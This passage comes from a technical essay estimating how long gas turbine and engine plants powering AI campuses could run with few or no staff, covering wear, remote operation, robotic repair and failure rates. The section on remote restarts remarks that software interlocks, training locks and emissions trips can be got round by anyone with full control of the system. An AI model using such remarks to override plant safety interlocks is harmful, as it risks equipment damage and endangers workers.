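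Large electrical equipment is a bigger risk. LM6000 owners reported 43 transformer incidents in 2013, with 7,951 hours of outage, and replacing one transformer took more than 5,000 of those hours. Repairs to two generator rotors took nearly 4,000 hours. The crew can reuse the generator from a failed turbine, but if a transformer that serves several turbines fails, it can cut off turbines that still work. The pooled-hours calculation doesn't allow for that.

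### Cutting the load or running cooler

Reducing the computing load is the surest way to make the turbines last, because an idle turbine uses up no running hours. A crew could clearly power a small load for many years longer than a large one. Based on running hours alone, nine new turbines used one at a time could supply about 29 MW for over 25 years, but the actual time would be far shorter because seals, hoses and electronics age even in an idle machine.

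Operators could also derate the turbines, running all nine at 74% of full output instead of resting two. Each turbine would then run constantly and reach 25,000 hours after 2.9 years, so derating helps only if running cooler slows wear enough to offset the extra hours. If GE's formula for older heavy-duty turbines holds below base load, the firing temperature would have to drop by about 14°F to break even.

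The turbine that Williams studied ran about 50°F below its base-load temperature at 84% output. With the same reduction, the nine turbines would last 7.0 years on GE's curve but 3.4 years on Williams's straight line. The lower figure is less than the 3.7 years the crew would get by resting two turbines at a time in rotation. These figures leave out random failures, which would be more frequent with all nine turbines running. Some LM6000 owners have reported early blade wear at low load. A sensible crew would try running one or two turbines at reduced output and compare their blades with the others' at the next borescope inspection.

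A crew that ignored emission limits would have less work, since it would not have to supply ammonia to the exhaust catalyst or, on many turbines, purified water to the combustor. LM6000 owners reported 136 forced outages from catalyst systems in 2013, more than 100 of which came from high carbon monoxide readings at one site. Those outages totaled only 118 hours, so relaxing the limits would save chemicals and labor but do little to preserve the turbines. The main benefit may be that operators could choose a cooler flame even if it burned less cleanly.

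### Taking parts from dead turbines

When a turbine fails for good, many of its parts still work, so a crew can sometimes build one working turbine from two that failed in different ways. For example, an engine with a wrecked compressor may still have a good hot section, which the crew could move to an engine whose hot section has worn out.

Airlines do the same when they run short of engines. Emerton's *Single aisle aircraft engines MRO* (2026) reports that 648 aircraft with one family of Pratt & Whitney engines were grounded at the peak in 2025, waiting for workshops. Aviation Week's *Flight Friday* (2026) reports that operators had few spare engines, so they sacrificed some aircraft to keep others flying.

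A plant can also repair a gas turbine with used parts. In May 2022, part of a combustor at Britain's Rocksavage power station melted and damaged the turbine blades behind it, four weeks after the turbine had passed an inspection. The manufacturer needed 46 to 48 weeks to make replacement parts. According to Power Magazine's *An Unplanned Outage, an Unconventional Plan, and a Global Collaboration*, the plant's engineers found used ones in storage at a power station in Buenos Aires and had the turbine running again by late November, about six months after the failure.

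Rocksavage needed a lot of outside help. The manufacturer and a Swiss firm inspected the used parts, American and British crews worked on the turbine, and outside workshops made smaller components. A Dutch company the plant approached could make some combustor parts but not a complete combustor. A campus with nine identical turbines would have donor parts close by, but its own crew would have to do all the work.

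The LM2500's compressor casing splits lengthwise, so technicians can open it and repair blades with the engine in place, according to Turbomachinery Magazine. The same repair on an engine without a split casing requires removing the engine, which can take weeks or months and cost $1.5 million to $3 million.

Salvaging parts from failed turbines mostly recovers the working life left in those parts. At the LM6000's failure rate, failures reduce how long nine new turbines last from 3.7 years to 2.7, so salvage could recover at most a year. It does not help a plant whose hot sections all wear out at the same time.

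To keep the plant running longer, the crew would have to restore worn parts. Lack of equipment and new parts would be a bigger obstacle than labor. The Navy's depot repaired up to 12 LM2500s a year with 20 workers, according to NAVAIR's *Artisans Breathe New Life into LM2500 Engines*, but it has specialist equipment that a campus would lack, and it replaces critical parts with new ones. Even so, its repaired engines lasted only 66% as long as new ones, though Driscoll and colleagues expected engines repaired to the Navy's newer standard to last more than 90% as long.

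If a campus could repair all nine engines once and each then lasted 66% of 25,000 hours, it could run at full load for another 2.4 years. Without new blades, it would probably gain much less time. A Russian power company rebuilt an LM6000 without GE, but the first rebuild took about a year and relied on several industrial partners.

### The same calculation for gas engines

A gas engine plant runs out of supplies long before its engines wear out. In the engine example from Pandey and colleagues, a plant has 26 engines of 11 MW each and runs 23 of them at about 80% output to supply the same 200 MW. If the engines burn as much oil per megawatt-hour as a Jenbacher J624 at full load, the plant needs about 1,200 liters of oil a day just for topping up. If each engine has 20 cylinders and a spark plug lasts 2,000 to 4,000 hours, the plant also uses 1,000 to 2,000 plugs a year.

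| What runs out | How long the plant can carry its full load | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | About 3 weeks | One road tanker of 25,000 liters in stock |
| Spark plugs | About 3 to 5½ months | New plugs at the start and no spares |
| Cylinder heads and pistons | 2.3 years | 18,000 hours, as on Wärtsilä's 50DF |
| The rest of the engine | 7.7 years | 60,000 hours, as on the J624, with heads and pistons reconditioned on site |

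The last two rows use the same method as for the turbines. For example, 26 engines × 18,000 hours ÷ 23 running engines is about 20,300 hours, or 2.3 years. Both rows assume new engines. A fleet that was half worn at the start would last half as long. If the operators ran 19 engines near full output instead of 23 at 80%, the heads and pistons would last 2.8 years, provided the higher load didn't wear them out faster. OpenAI's Shackelford County plant would have similar results, because it has about the same proportion of engines in reserve.

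Oil and spark plugs are easy to store. A three-year supply of oil for topping up is about 1.3 million liters, which would fit in a tank 10 meters high and 13 meters across, and the spark plugs for the same period would fit in a small storeroom. An owner preparing to run without deliveries could buy both within months, whereas turbine blades can take years to arrive.

A crew without such a stock could still gain some time. Technicians can reset the gap on worn spark plugs. They can also filter old oil and use it for longer if laboratory tests show that it still protects the engine. They could substitute oil made for trucks or ships, but the additives in many of these oils leave ash in a gas engine's cylinders. A local workshop that could blend a suitable oil would help much more, but it would need base oil and additives. Spark plugs are harder to make than oil because the insulator has to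 withstand high voltage and the heat of combustion.

As long as it has oil and spark plugs, an engine plant copes with failures better than a turbine plant. At full output, 19 engines can supply the 200 MW, so the plant can lose seven of its 26 before it has to cut the load, while the nine-turbine plant can lose only two. The 18,000-hour limit is also less strict than the limit on a turbine's hot section, because an ordinary machine shop can recondition many of the worn parts.

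## How much of the work can be done remotely or by robots?

Operators can already run a gas power plant from another city. Inspection is partly automated, although a person usually has to put the camera into the machine. People still do almost all repairs at working plants. Robots have repaired turbine parts, but mostly in workshops and demonstrations.

### Running a plant from another city

PROENERGY, the American firm that overhauls LM turbines, also controls power plants from two remote operations centers, in Missouri and Texas. According to PROENERGY's *Remote Operations Centers* (2025), the operators average 20 years' experience and watch the turbines around the clock. They can start a turbine in less than ten minutes, and stop or adjust it if something looks wrong.

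The plants they control still have people on site. In 2022 the company ran 30 LM6000s at four peaking plants around Houston. Each eight-turbine plant had a supervisor, a mechanic, an instrument and electrical technician, and an auxiliary operator, according to Combined Cycle Journal's *H O Clarke, Topaz, and Braes Bayou*. Ten-turbine plants had a second technician, and traveling crews of four came in for larger jobs. A peaking plant in Greenville, Ohio, also has a crew of four, according to Ohio Cooperative Living's *At their peak*.

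These crews are small partly because peakers seldom run. The Houston turbines generated about 1.3 million MWh in 2022, or 10% of what they could have produced at full output all year. That is about 900 hours at full output per turbine, or 7,200 turbine-hours for a plant with eight. A data center that keeps seven turbines running all year accumulates about 61,000 turbine-hours. Four people would probably not be enough for that, although the workload doesn't rise in proportion to running hours, because starts cause much of a peaker's wear and some jobs are due by the calendar.

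Some plants have no permanent staff on site. The town of Nephi, Utah, has two Caterpillar G3520H engines, close relatives of those at Meta's Socrates South. Operators run them from 35 miles away using cameras and meter readings, Caterpillar reports. One employee maintains the plant and calls in the local Caterpillar dealer for heavy work. The 300 MW gas plant at Leipheim in Bavaria, which supports the grid in emergencies, is much larger. Siemens Energy runs it entirely from Erlangen, according to POWER Magazine's *How Remote Operations Centers Are Reshaping Power Plant Operations*.

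Siemens Energy connects its control rooms to the plants by several independent routes, including cable, mobile networks and sometimes satellite. If an unstaffed site loses all of them, the company sends an operator, and the turbine shuts down automatically if that person is delayed. A plant set up this way would stop soon after losing contact, even with its turbines in perfect condition, unless someone had changed the control settings.

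How often someone has to drive to the site depends on the machine. PROENERGY's *Lifecycle Care* reports that the company's six sites made more than 11,000 starts in 2024. At the Houston plants, about 1% of starts failed in 2022. At that rate, the six sites would have had about 110 failed starts in 2024, or two a week, although operators could have cleared some from the control room.

For gas engines, INNIO says it corrects more than half of unexpected events remotely across about 13,000 connected machines, so up to half need a visit. GE, which used to own INNIO's Jenbacher engine business, claimed 50% for an earlier version of the same system. Both are rounded marketing figures, but they suggest that years of software improvements have done little to reduce the share of events that need a visit.

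Small faults can also go unnoticed while a site is empty. Combined Cycle Journal's *CalPeak-Midway* describes six remotely operated generating units, spread over 544 miles of California, whose crews work only on weekdays. Over one weekend, a bottle of calibration gas for one unit's emissions monitor drained, and the unit then ran without any. The owner has since installed pressure sensors that raise an alarm early, but an employee still has to change the bottle.

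### Which shutdowns can an operator reset from a distance?

A remote operator can often restart a turbine after a brief disturbance, but not after a fault that may have damaged it. GE Energy's *TM2500+ Gen VI Package Familiarization*, a training course for the trailer-mounted version of the LM2500, puts the number of conditions that can stop the machine at more than 200. The controls respond in one of five ways:

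| Type of stop | What happens | Chance to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Normal shutdown | Load falls gradually, then the turbine idles for up to five minutes | Operator can cancel it if the fault clears in time |
| Reduction to minimum load | Load falls within 20 seconds | Five minutes, then a normal shutdown |
| Step to idle | Load drops at once | Ten seconds, then an emergency stop without cranking |
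| Emergency stop with cranking | Fuel cuts off at once and the starter later turns the shaft for 15 minutes | No cancellation, but turning the shaft cools it evenly |
| Emergency stop without cranking | Fuel cuts off at once and the shaft coasts down | Four-hour lockout if the turbine stays hot and nobody cranks it within about ten minutes |

The four-hour lockout protects a hot rotor. After a sudden stop, the casing cools and shrinks faster than the rotor inside it, so the small gap at the blade tips closes and the rotor can stick. Forcing it to turn with the starter could damage the blades. A hot rotor that stands still can also bend, because its upper side stays warmer than its lower side.

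On an older LM2500 or LM6000, an operator may have to enter the turbine enclosure and check the rotor before restarting the turbine early. GE's *4-Hour Lockout Avoidance* describes an upgrade that makes this unnecessary after less serious trips. The starter rolls the rotor slowly, at 80 to 120 revolutions per minute, while operators deal with the fault. If slow rolling isn't advisable, the controls can test every 15 minutes whether the rotor is still stuck.

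Other lockouts last until someone has corrected the fault. On Solar's Titan 250, an operator can reset a "nonlockout" stop once conditions return to normal, according to ManualsOnline's *Titan 250*. A "lockout" stop follows a serious malfunction, and the controls block a restart until the crew has dealt with it. Restarting before then could wreck an engine that needed only a cheap repair. A remote operator can see that a bearing is hot and vibrating but can't open it to find out why.

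Unburned gas in the exhaust is an additional hazard with gas engines. A manual for MTU gas engines, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Remedy the cause, re-enable starting* (2015), forbids a remote start immediately after an emergency stop. The engine must first turn for longer than usual with the ignition off to clear the gas. If the stop has tripped the safety valve on the gas supply, someone has to reset it by hand. For Jenbacher engines, INNIO's *Remote Engine Operation* offers remote alarm resets, but only to users with special training whose company has signed an agreement accepting responsibility.

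Training requirements and software locks don't physically prevent a restart, so anyone with full control of the system might get around them. A hand valve is harder to get around, but an owner can replace it in advance. Workers at the Rolling Hills power plant replaced a manual fuel-gas valve with one that the control system could move, according to Combined Cycle Journal's *501F Best Practices*. They then programmed a single button to equalize the gas pressure, reset any trips and start the turbine.

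### What robots and software can inspect

Robots can already do part of an operator's daily walk around the machines. GE Vernova's *Power Couple* describes how the company linked its monitoring software to walking robots, made by the Swiss firm ANYbotics, that can inspect the outside of a gas turbine. Siemens' *Humanoids loading crates and robot dogs sniffing out gas leaks* (2026) also describes four-legged robots working in industrial maintenance.

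Inside the turbine, most of the progress is in software that helps human inspectors. In April 2026, GE Aerospace and Waygate Technologies, a Baker Hughes business, released inspection templates for the GEnx jet engine. The borescope's screen shows the inspector the correct view of each high-pressure turbine blade, and the software labels the images and helps measure damage. GE Aerospace (2026) says this makes inspections more consistent and shortens training. Pratt & Whitney is also adding AI to its borescope inspections (Epstein, 2026), and Rolls-Royce's *Intelligent borescope method* describes a comparable system.

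These tools are made for airline engines, so an LM2500 or LM6000 would need its own templates. GE also has a robot that puts the borescope in a standard position inside the engine, according to Aviation Week's *GE Accelerates Aftermarket Technology*. At a power plant, someone would still have to open the enclosure and unscrew the inspection plugs, which sometimes stick.

Robotic inspection of generators is further along. By 2016 GE was supplying crawling robots that could carry probes through a 9 mm gap between the generator's rotor and the stationary part around it, according to GE's *Little robots boost reliability of big power plants* (2016). SREU (2026) reports that the inspection company DEKRA presented its own generator robots at a webinar in April 2026. Technicians still have to bring the robot to the site and insert it, but they no longer have to remove the rotor. GE Aerospace designed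 a soft robot called Sensiworm to crawl through turbines, and it has measured coating thickness in laboratory tests.

### Repairs inside the engine and in the depot

A technician can sometimes repair a nicked compressor blade without opening the engine, by passing a thin grinding tool through an inspection port and smoothing the nick so it won't grow into a crack. Few people are qualified to do this, so Rolls-Royce developed a robot for it. According to FlightGlobal's *Rolls foresees boreblending robot*, ordinary technicians fit the robot to the engine and a specialist elsewhere controls it over a data link. Aerospace Testing International reported in 2018 that Rolls-Royce planned to have the robot in use within two years.

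Research teams have demonstrated robotic repairs. *Robotic boreblending* describes a five-jointed robot that worked through a narrow port and repaired a high-pressure compressor blade. *Development of a novel system for in situ repair of aeroengine airfoil* reports a successful test of a laser tool on a flexible arm inside a Rolls-Royce Trent jet engine. The laser affected less than 0.03 mm of the metal's surface, and its effect on fatigue life was comparable to that of other repair methods. *Grinding of worn rotor blades*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes another grinding robot, still in development, which checks its work with a camera.

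These robots would help if dust or debris damaged a compressor. They only remove metal, so they can't replace a cracked turbine blade or restore its coating, and they wouldn't postpone a hot-section exchange that is due because of heat damage.

Robots do more in depots, where workers can bring each part to a fixed station. *Adaptive robot grinding improves turbine blade repair* (2003) described a cell in which a robot held a repaired blade against a grinding belt. Wear slightly changes each blade's shape, so the robot couldn't just repeat a path taught on a new one. According to Tech-Labs' *Fan Blade Inspection and Repair Courtesy of AV&R* (2023), a newer cell inspects and finishes parts in 30 minutes to two hours, a job that used to take up to several days. Those times are a vendor's claim, but the cell was a commercial product rather than a laboratory test.

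In the fall of 2024, GE Aerospace began using robots with optical scanners to inspect parts such as turbine disks, with human operators planning the movements. Aviation Week's *How Robotic Systems Are Making MRO Quicker, Safer* reports that another robot, at a repair shop in Singapore, checks the 159 items in an engine-change kit within 20 minutes. GE Vernova's *Advancing turbine innovation* describes a $20 million investment in its own Singapore center, partly for AI-guided robots. Depots may need fewer people per overhaul, but crews still have to remove the engine from the plant and ship it to the depot.

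### Humanoid robots at a gas plant

The test closest to the work at an AI campus is at a gas turbine plant in Neijiang, China, owned by the state power company Huadian. Two humanoid robots are meant to connect and disconnect 6,000-volt equipment, where an electric arc can burn a worker. Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported that in August 2026 engineers were still testing whether the robots could navigate the narrow aisles between the cabinets. The robots were due to start regular work in November. The newspaper gives no success rate, so it's hard to judge how close they were to working alone.

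Elsewhere, humanoids mostly carry things. Siemens (2026) announced in April that it was deploying the HMND 01, made by the company Humanoid, in industrial operations. Siemens has also shown a humanoid loading crates at its Erlangen plant. Moving crates would be useful in a storeroom, but it requires much less force and precision than engine repair.

### A spark-plug change, step by step

A spark-plug change is one of the simplest repairs on a gas engine. On a Jenbacher J624, the technician repeats the middle steps of the change at each of the 24 cylinders.

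| Step | What robots or remote operators had shown by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stop the engine | Routine by remote control |
| Isolate the power and gas, and lock them off | Partly: robots at Neijiang were training on switchgear |
| Bring the tools and new plugs | Partly: humanoids carry crates in a factory |
| Remove the ignition lead or coil | No known demonstration on an installed gas engine |
| Clean around the plug and unscrew it | No known demonstration on an installed gas engine |
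| Examine the old plug | Partly: software helps inspectors examine turbine blades |
| Check the new plug's gap | No known demonstration as part of this job |
| Start the thread and tighten the plug to the right torque | Partly: factory robots tighten bolts at fixed stations |
| Refit the ignition lead and collect the tools | No known demonstration on an installed gas engine |
| Remove the locks, restart, and check for misfires | Restart and checks are routine by remote control; removing the locks isn't |

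A robot would have to be very reliable to do the whole job. If each plug took six steps, an engine with 24 plugs would need 144. A robot that succeeded at each step 99% of the time would finish an engine without a mistake only 24% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 87% of the time. Many mistakes would be harmless, since the robot could pick up a dropped socket and try again. But if it forced a plug in at an angle, it could ruin the thread in the cylinder head, and someone would have to repair or replace the head.

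Exchanging a turbine's engine is much harder, because a field team has to move an engine weighing several tonnes without hitting anything and align the replacement with the generator. No robot is known to have done the whole job.

### How AI lowers the skill needed on site

AI already helps crews find faults, but it can't repair them. Siemens Energy's software looks for unusual patterns in a plant's sensor data and passes them to engineers, who decide whether they matter. At one German plant, it detected a slight change in a turbine rotor's vibration. The remote team confirmed the risk, and the plant made the repair before the fault could force the turbine to stop. INNIO's system runs more than ten million checks a day, or about 770 for each connected engine.

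An early warning can also give a site time to get a replacement engine. At one of the Houston sites, the monitoring system warned that a bearing in an LM6000 was about to fail, Combined Cycle Journal reports. The crew changed how the turbine ran to reduce the strain, and operators at the remote center watched it constantly until a replacement engine arrived. This prevented further damage to the original engine, but a crew still had to swap it out.

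Remote experts also guide less experienced staff. Siemens Energy's operators have talked new plant staff through unfamiliar procedures and supervised start-ups after major equipment failures. A current AI model with the manuals, the sensor data and a video link could probably do much of this coaching. A campus might then be able to use general mechanics with the right tools where it now needs turbine specialists. This would reduce the training required more than the number of people, because physical tasks such as lifting an engine would still need as many workers.

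### Will robots close the gap soon?

Companies have a strong incentive to automate this work because skilled crews are scarce. *Is the Smart Money Buying Operators Rather Than Megawatts?* (Larson, September 2026) describes the Japanese group Kyuden's $126 million purchase of IHI Power, which runs power plants for their owners. In 2021, IHI had opened a center for starting and stopping peaker plants remotely (Turbomachinery Magazine, *IHI debuts new remote operating center*, 2021).

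Investment in robots is also growing. *China's Energy Industry Is Becoming Testing Ground for Embodied AI* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that China National Petroleum Corporation plans a joint venture with two robotics companies and that China Southern Power Grid is working with robot makers. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids from the American firm Apptronik in its warehouses over four years. Owners could also design new plants to suit robots, with motorized valves, wide aisles and parts that a robot can grip, much as Rolling Hills replaced its hand valve.

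However, GXO's plan depends on successful trials, and warehouse work is easier than engine repair. Touch remains difficult for robots. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily Online, July 2026) described separating two pieces of fabric as a demanding test for a humanoid. Metal parts are stiffer and easier to hold, but a mechanic often relies on touch to tell whether a bolt is turning freely or about to break.

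Getting to a part can take longer than repairing it. On heavy-duty turbines, crews spend 30 to 40% of their labor hours during an outage removing components to reach the turbine, according to GE Vernova's *Rotor-in major inspection*. These jobs vary from site to site and involve stuck fasteners and heavy lifts. GE Vernova has put some of its robotics money into improving manufacturing, where conditions are more predictable. It bought Robotech Automation for this purpose, as Bigica (2026) reports in *GE Vernova Acquires Robotech Automation to Advance Robotics in Turbomachinery Manufacturing*.

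Robots also need maintenance. *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes a van that the Japanese company GMO introduced in September 2026 to take an engineer to broken humanoid robots. A plant that replaced its crew with robots would need spare motors, batteries and hands, and some robots would have to be able to repair the others.

The skeptical case looks stronger for the next two or three years, because the Neijiang robots were still practicing moving around a switch room in August. After that, the answer depends mostly on how quickly robots' hands improve, which is hard to predict. Gas engine plants will probably be automated before turbine plants. Shackelford County's hundreds of identical engines need about 40 minor services a week, so a robot would get constant practice at the same few jobs, and one that learned to service a single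 J624 could service them all. A turbine's engine may need exchanging only once in several years, so a robot would get little practice, and one bad lift could cost millions of dollars.

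## How long would a plant run with nobody on site?

With nobody on site, a nine-turbine plant would probably carry its full load for three weeks to three months, and its last turbine would probably stop within about a year. A gas engine plant with a small oil tank might last only a month. These estimates assume that gas keeps arriving, that computers can operate the controls, and that no people or robots make repairs.

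### How often turbines fail

Shorthill and colleagues studied a data center with a nuclear reactor and backup gas turbines. They used a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 5,071 hours per turbine and an average repair time of 27 hours. Both figures come from a 2007 reliability handbook by the IEEE, an engineering society. The handbook lists 290 failures in 167.9 turbine-years of service. That is about 1.73 failures per turbine a year, or one every 5,071 hours if the turbines ran continuously.

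The Idaho team applied the handbook's figures to 52 MW aeroderivative turbines, but the figures came from turbines of 0.75 to 7 MW. If those smaller turbines were idle for part of each year, they failed more often per running hour than one would calculate from the 5,071 figure.

The reactor alone would power the team's 300 MW data center 91.3% of the time. Six backup turbines, just enough to carry the load, raise this to 99.55%, and nine raise it to 99.99999%. The model leaves out transformers and distribution equipment, and none of its inputs covers a fault that stops several turbines at once.

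Such high availability depends on quick repairs. In the earlier example, nine 30 MW turbines supply 200 MW. If all nine normally run, failures are independent, and a crew repairs each failure in 27 hours, three turbines would be down at once about once in 83 years. The plant would then fall short of its full load for about nine hours.

### The same plant without repairs

Without a crew, each failure is permanent. If every turbine has the same constant failure rate, the average wait for the next failure is

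wait = MTBF ÷ number of turbines still running

The plant can carry 200 MW with seven turbines but not with six, so it loses full load at the third failure:

5,071 × (1/9 + 1/8 + 1/7) = about 1,920 hours, or 80 days

The plant needs four turbines to carry half load. On average, the sixth failure leaves it with too few after about 210 days, and the last turbine stops after about 600 days. The time between failures grows because fewer turbines are left to fail, and the plant runs on a single turbine for 211 of the 600 days.

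These figures are averages. By the same calculation, one plant in ten would drop below full load within a month, and one in ten would stay at full load for more than 140 days.

The computers could instead run seven turbines and start the other two when needed. Idle turbines don't accumulate running hours, so full load would last about 90 days, ten more than with all nine running. That estimate allows for the 1.4% of starts that fail in the Idaho model. The risk is that if one of the seven trips, the batteries must cover the gap until another starts. With all nine running at 74% of full output, the remaining eight can take over the load.

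In either case, the third failure leaves 180 MW of generation for a 200 MW load, a 10% shortage, and the generators slow down unless the controls switch off some computers almost at once. If the generators slow too much, protective relays disconnect the remaining turbines too, causing a blackout.

### What larger turbines have done

Data from larger turbines suggest that 5,071 hours is optimistic. Combined Cycle Journal reports that LM2500s in one reliability database ran for about 3.5 million hours from 2009 to 2013, or about 700,000 hours a year. Their owners reported 477 forced outages in 2013, which at that rate is about one for every 1,470 running hours.

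Older heavy-duty turbines tripped at a similar rate. Combined Cycle Journal's *By the Numbers* reports that GE's E-class machines ran 2,400 to 3,100 hours a year between 2001 and 2010 and tripped under load about twice a year, or roughly once every 1,200 to 1,550 hours of operation.

The time lost to faults supports the same conclusion. By the Idaho team's figures, a turbine is down for unplanned repairs about 0.5% of the time. LM2500s in constant use averaged 1.2% from 2009 to 2013, and LM6000s averaged 2.0%.

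However, 1,470 hours is probably too low for an off-grid data center, because it includes grid faults and because some of the turbines were peakers, which start often and can fail while starting. The right number for an AI campus is probably between 1,470 and 5,071 hours, so the plant would hold full load for 23 to 80 days.

### If computers can clear most faults

Many forced outages are minor. Only 27 of the LM2500 outages in those five years required removing the engine, and remote operators can reset some of the others. INNIO claims that more than half of outages on its gas engines can be reset remotely. There is no public figure for turbines, but if computers could clear as many as 80% of failures, only one in five would be permanent. With random failures as the only limit, the plant would then last five times as long.

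| Failure rate | Full load lost | Half load lost | Last turbine stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM2500 estimate, nothing cleared | 23 days | 61 days | 173 days |
| IEEE figure, nothing cleared | 80 days | 210 days | 598 days |
| LM2500 estimate, 80% cleared | 116 days | 305 days | 2.4 years |
| IEEE figure, 80% cleared | 400 days | 2.9 years | 8.2 years |

The bottom row isn't realistic because the turbines would wear out first. After 400 days of constant running, each turbine would have missed two borescope inspections. After 2.9 years it would reach 25,000 hours, when the hot section is normally due for replacement, and after 8.2 years it would be more than 20,000 hours past its major overhaul. Missed routine servicing, such as changing air filters and replacing leaking hoses, would matter even sooner.

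A remote reset also does not fix the cause of the fault. The *2019-20 NT Power System Performance Review* by the Utilities Commission, the energy regulator in Australia's Northern Territory, found that a generating unit that had tripped seemed more likely to trip again on the same day. The review attributed this to unresolved faults and called for more thorough investigation of each trip. An AI system could do much of that investigation from sensor data, but a person would still have to make repairs such as tightening a loose wire.

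### Faults that stop every machine

The calculation assumes that turbines fail independently. Turbines at the same site share a gas supply, a control network, the outside air and often a transformer, so a single fault can stop several or all of them.

A large gas plant in Taiwan failed this way in 2017. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan power system fails on gas incident* reports that control software sent an abnormal signal that closed a valve and cut off the fuel to six combined-cycle units. The loss of fuel was enough to trip all six without any turbine defect. The grid lost about 4,200 MW, and 6.68 million homes and businesses lost power.

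Gas equipment causes trouble at aeroderivative plants too. A former manager at Arizona Public Service, whose plants included ten LM6000s and five larger LMS100s, reported 831 failed starts or losses of generation since October 2016 at a 2024 user meeting. According to Combined Cycle Journal, the five main causes included the station that regulates gas pressure and the system that delivers gas to the turbines, so turbines can lose fuel even when gas is reaching the site.

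Another of the five causes was the ammonia system for the exhaust. A computer with full access to the controls could probably override an emissions trip, but it couldn't override a stuck gas regulator.

Transformers are a further weak point. In 2013, step-up transformers serving seven LM2500s at two sites failed for unknown reasons.

Because the turbines all draw in the same air, a dust storm or wildfire smoke could clog all nine sets of filters within days. A fire is more likely to start in one turbine's enclosure, but it can spread or damage shared cables. Even a false alarm may cause the suppression system to empty its gas cylinders, which someone then has to replace.

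Spare machines offer little protection against a shared fault. In March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky lost all three of its running diesel generators in a storm off Norway and came within about a ship's length of running aground. The generators stopped within 19 minutes of each other, according to Cruise Industry News' *Viking Sky Report* (2019). Their oil tanks were 28 to 40% full, while the manufacturer recommended 68 to 70%, and the ship's rolling and pitching left the engines without lubrication.

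Norwegian authorities disagreed about whether a fourth generator, already out of service when the Viking Sky left port, would have helped. Norway's accident investigators, the NSIA, concluded in *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) that the ship lacked the required redundancy and should not have sailed. The regulator, the Norwegian Maritime Authority, replied in its *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* that oil was low in all four tanks, so a blackout would probably have happened anyway. The regulator is more convincing on this point, since a fourth engine with too little oil would have had the same problem.

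The investigators also found that the ship's remote oil-level measurements were inaccurate. Computers running an unstaffed power plant would depend on the same kind of sensor, and nobody would be there to check its readings with a dipstick.

Studies of data center power often miss this kind of failure. *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2026) simulates a data center with gas turbines, fuel cells and batteries, and finds that they can supply its full load after any single equipment outage. This standard reliability test doesn't cover several machines failing together.

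The off-grid gas plant in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) includes enough diesel generators to power the whole facility. These would help an unstaffed plant get through a fault in the gas system, but only until their fuel ran out.

It is hard to estimate how often a shared fault would stop a whole plant and prevent a remote restart. If such a fault happened once a year on average, and turbines otherwise failed at the IEEE rate, full load would last 70 days instead of 80, and the last turbine would stop after about 280 days instead of 600. Shared faults have little effect on the first few weeks but make it much less likely that one or two turbines will keep running for a long time.

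### Restarting after a blackout

A plant that has lost all power needs electricity to start generating again. Batteries keep the controls working while a small black-start generator, or a larger battery, powers the oil pumps, fans and starter. The first turbine then starts and connects to the unpowered network, and the others join it one at a time, matching its frequency. The computers have to restart in small groups, because a large sudden load could stop the first turbine again.

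If the plant also powers the computers that operate its controls, those computers have to finish this before their batteries run out. Pandey and colleagues say that large battery installations typically store two to four hours of power. The batteries would last much longer if the campus shut down everything except the control computers.

On Viking Sky, a trained crew needed 39 minutes to restore enough power to move the ship slowly. The crew had practiced for blackouts, but never for one without a standby generator. The engineers had to work through a sequence of steps on a complex control system and add oil. Software could be given the sequence in advance, but it couldn't add the oil unless the plant had pumps and motorized valves to do it.

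Restoring power on land can take longer. At the Taiwanese plant, checking and restarting the gas units took two hours. In October 2019, a blackout of the isolated power system in Alice Springs, central Australia, left about 12,000 customers without power for between 30 minutes and ten hours, according to the Utilities Commission's *August 2024 Progress Report*. The system had recently added ten 4.1 MW Jenbacher engines and a 5 MW battery, according to the Australian Energy Council's *Is there a cloud over NT’s energy transition?* It is therefore one of the closer comparisons for an off-grid campus with gas engines.

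Staff at Alice Springs didn't have up-to-date restart procedures when the power system blacked out, according to RenewEconomy's *NT sacks energy chiefs after report into Alice Springs system black*. The Northern Territory government dismissed the heads of both the generating company and the network operator. An AI system that had rehearsed the restart procedure in simulation might be better prepared.

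Equipment failures are harder to avoid. The Utilities Commission found that during a blackout in Darwin, Australia, a control fault delayed a new black-start generator, and a second black-start generator also had problems. Emergency equipment is idle most of the time, so a fault can go unnoticed until the plant needs the equipment.

The turbines themselves may also fail to restart. At the Idaho team's failure rate of 1.4% per attempt, there is a 12% chance that at least one of nine turbines fails on its first try. That rate comes from regularly maintained turbines. On some LM2500s, the interlocking teeth on a drive shaft had worn down, and crews usually discovered this only when the engine wouldn't start after a shutdown. An unattended turbine could run for months with this wear and then fail to start after its first stop.

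A sudden stop can also trigger the four-hour lockout that protects a hot rotor. The wait doesn't damage the turbine, but the campus could drain most or all of its batteries' charge in that time if it hasn't cut its load.

### Failure rates rise as servicing is missed

The IEEE and LM2500 figures come from turbines whose crews changed filters, cleaned connectors and fixed small leaks. In an empty plant, these problems would accumulate. According to Combined Cycle Journal, LM2500 owners at a 2025 meeting described repeated hose failures on the part that separates air from oil, and reported how quickly the engines lost oil. If no crew is there to replace the hose and top up the tank, the leak continues until a low-oil alarm stops the engine.

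Nobody has published failure rates for turbines with no maintenance at all. The Frame 5 turbine in Nigeria failed about once every 43 running hours, but it had gone years without most of its major inspections, so that rate is too high for the first few months without staff.

Suppose that a turbine's failure rate starts at the IEEE value and rises steadily, doubling by 4,000 hours, when the first borescope inspection is due. The plant could then carry full load for about 64 days instead of 80, and half load for about 140 days instead of 210. The last turbine would stop after about 300 days instead of 600. The doubling by 4,000 hours is a guess, but any steady rise would shorten these times, and the last turbines would lose the most.

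### Engines that ran for 30 days untouched

The US Navy has tested how long engines can run without people because it wants ships with no crew. Congress required it to run each engine system for 720 hours, or 30 days, before it could begin developing a large unmanned ship. The rules allowed no human intervention or maintenance. The U.S. Navy (2024) announced that four teams had succeeded by March 2024, using Caterpillar, Cummins and MTU diesels. Two more had succeeded by December, according to a second announcement (U.S. Navy, 2024).

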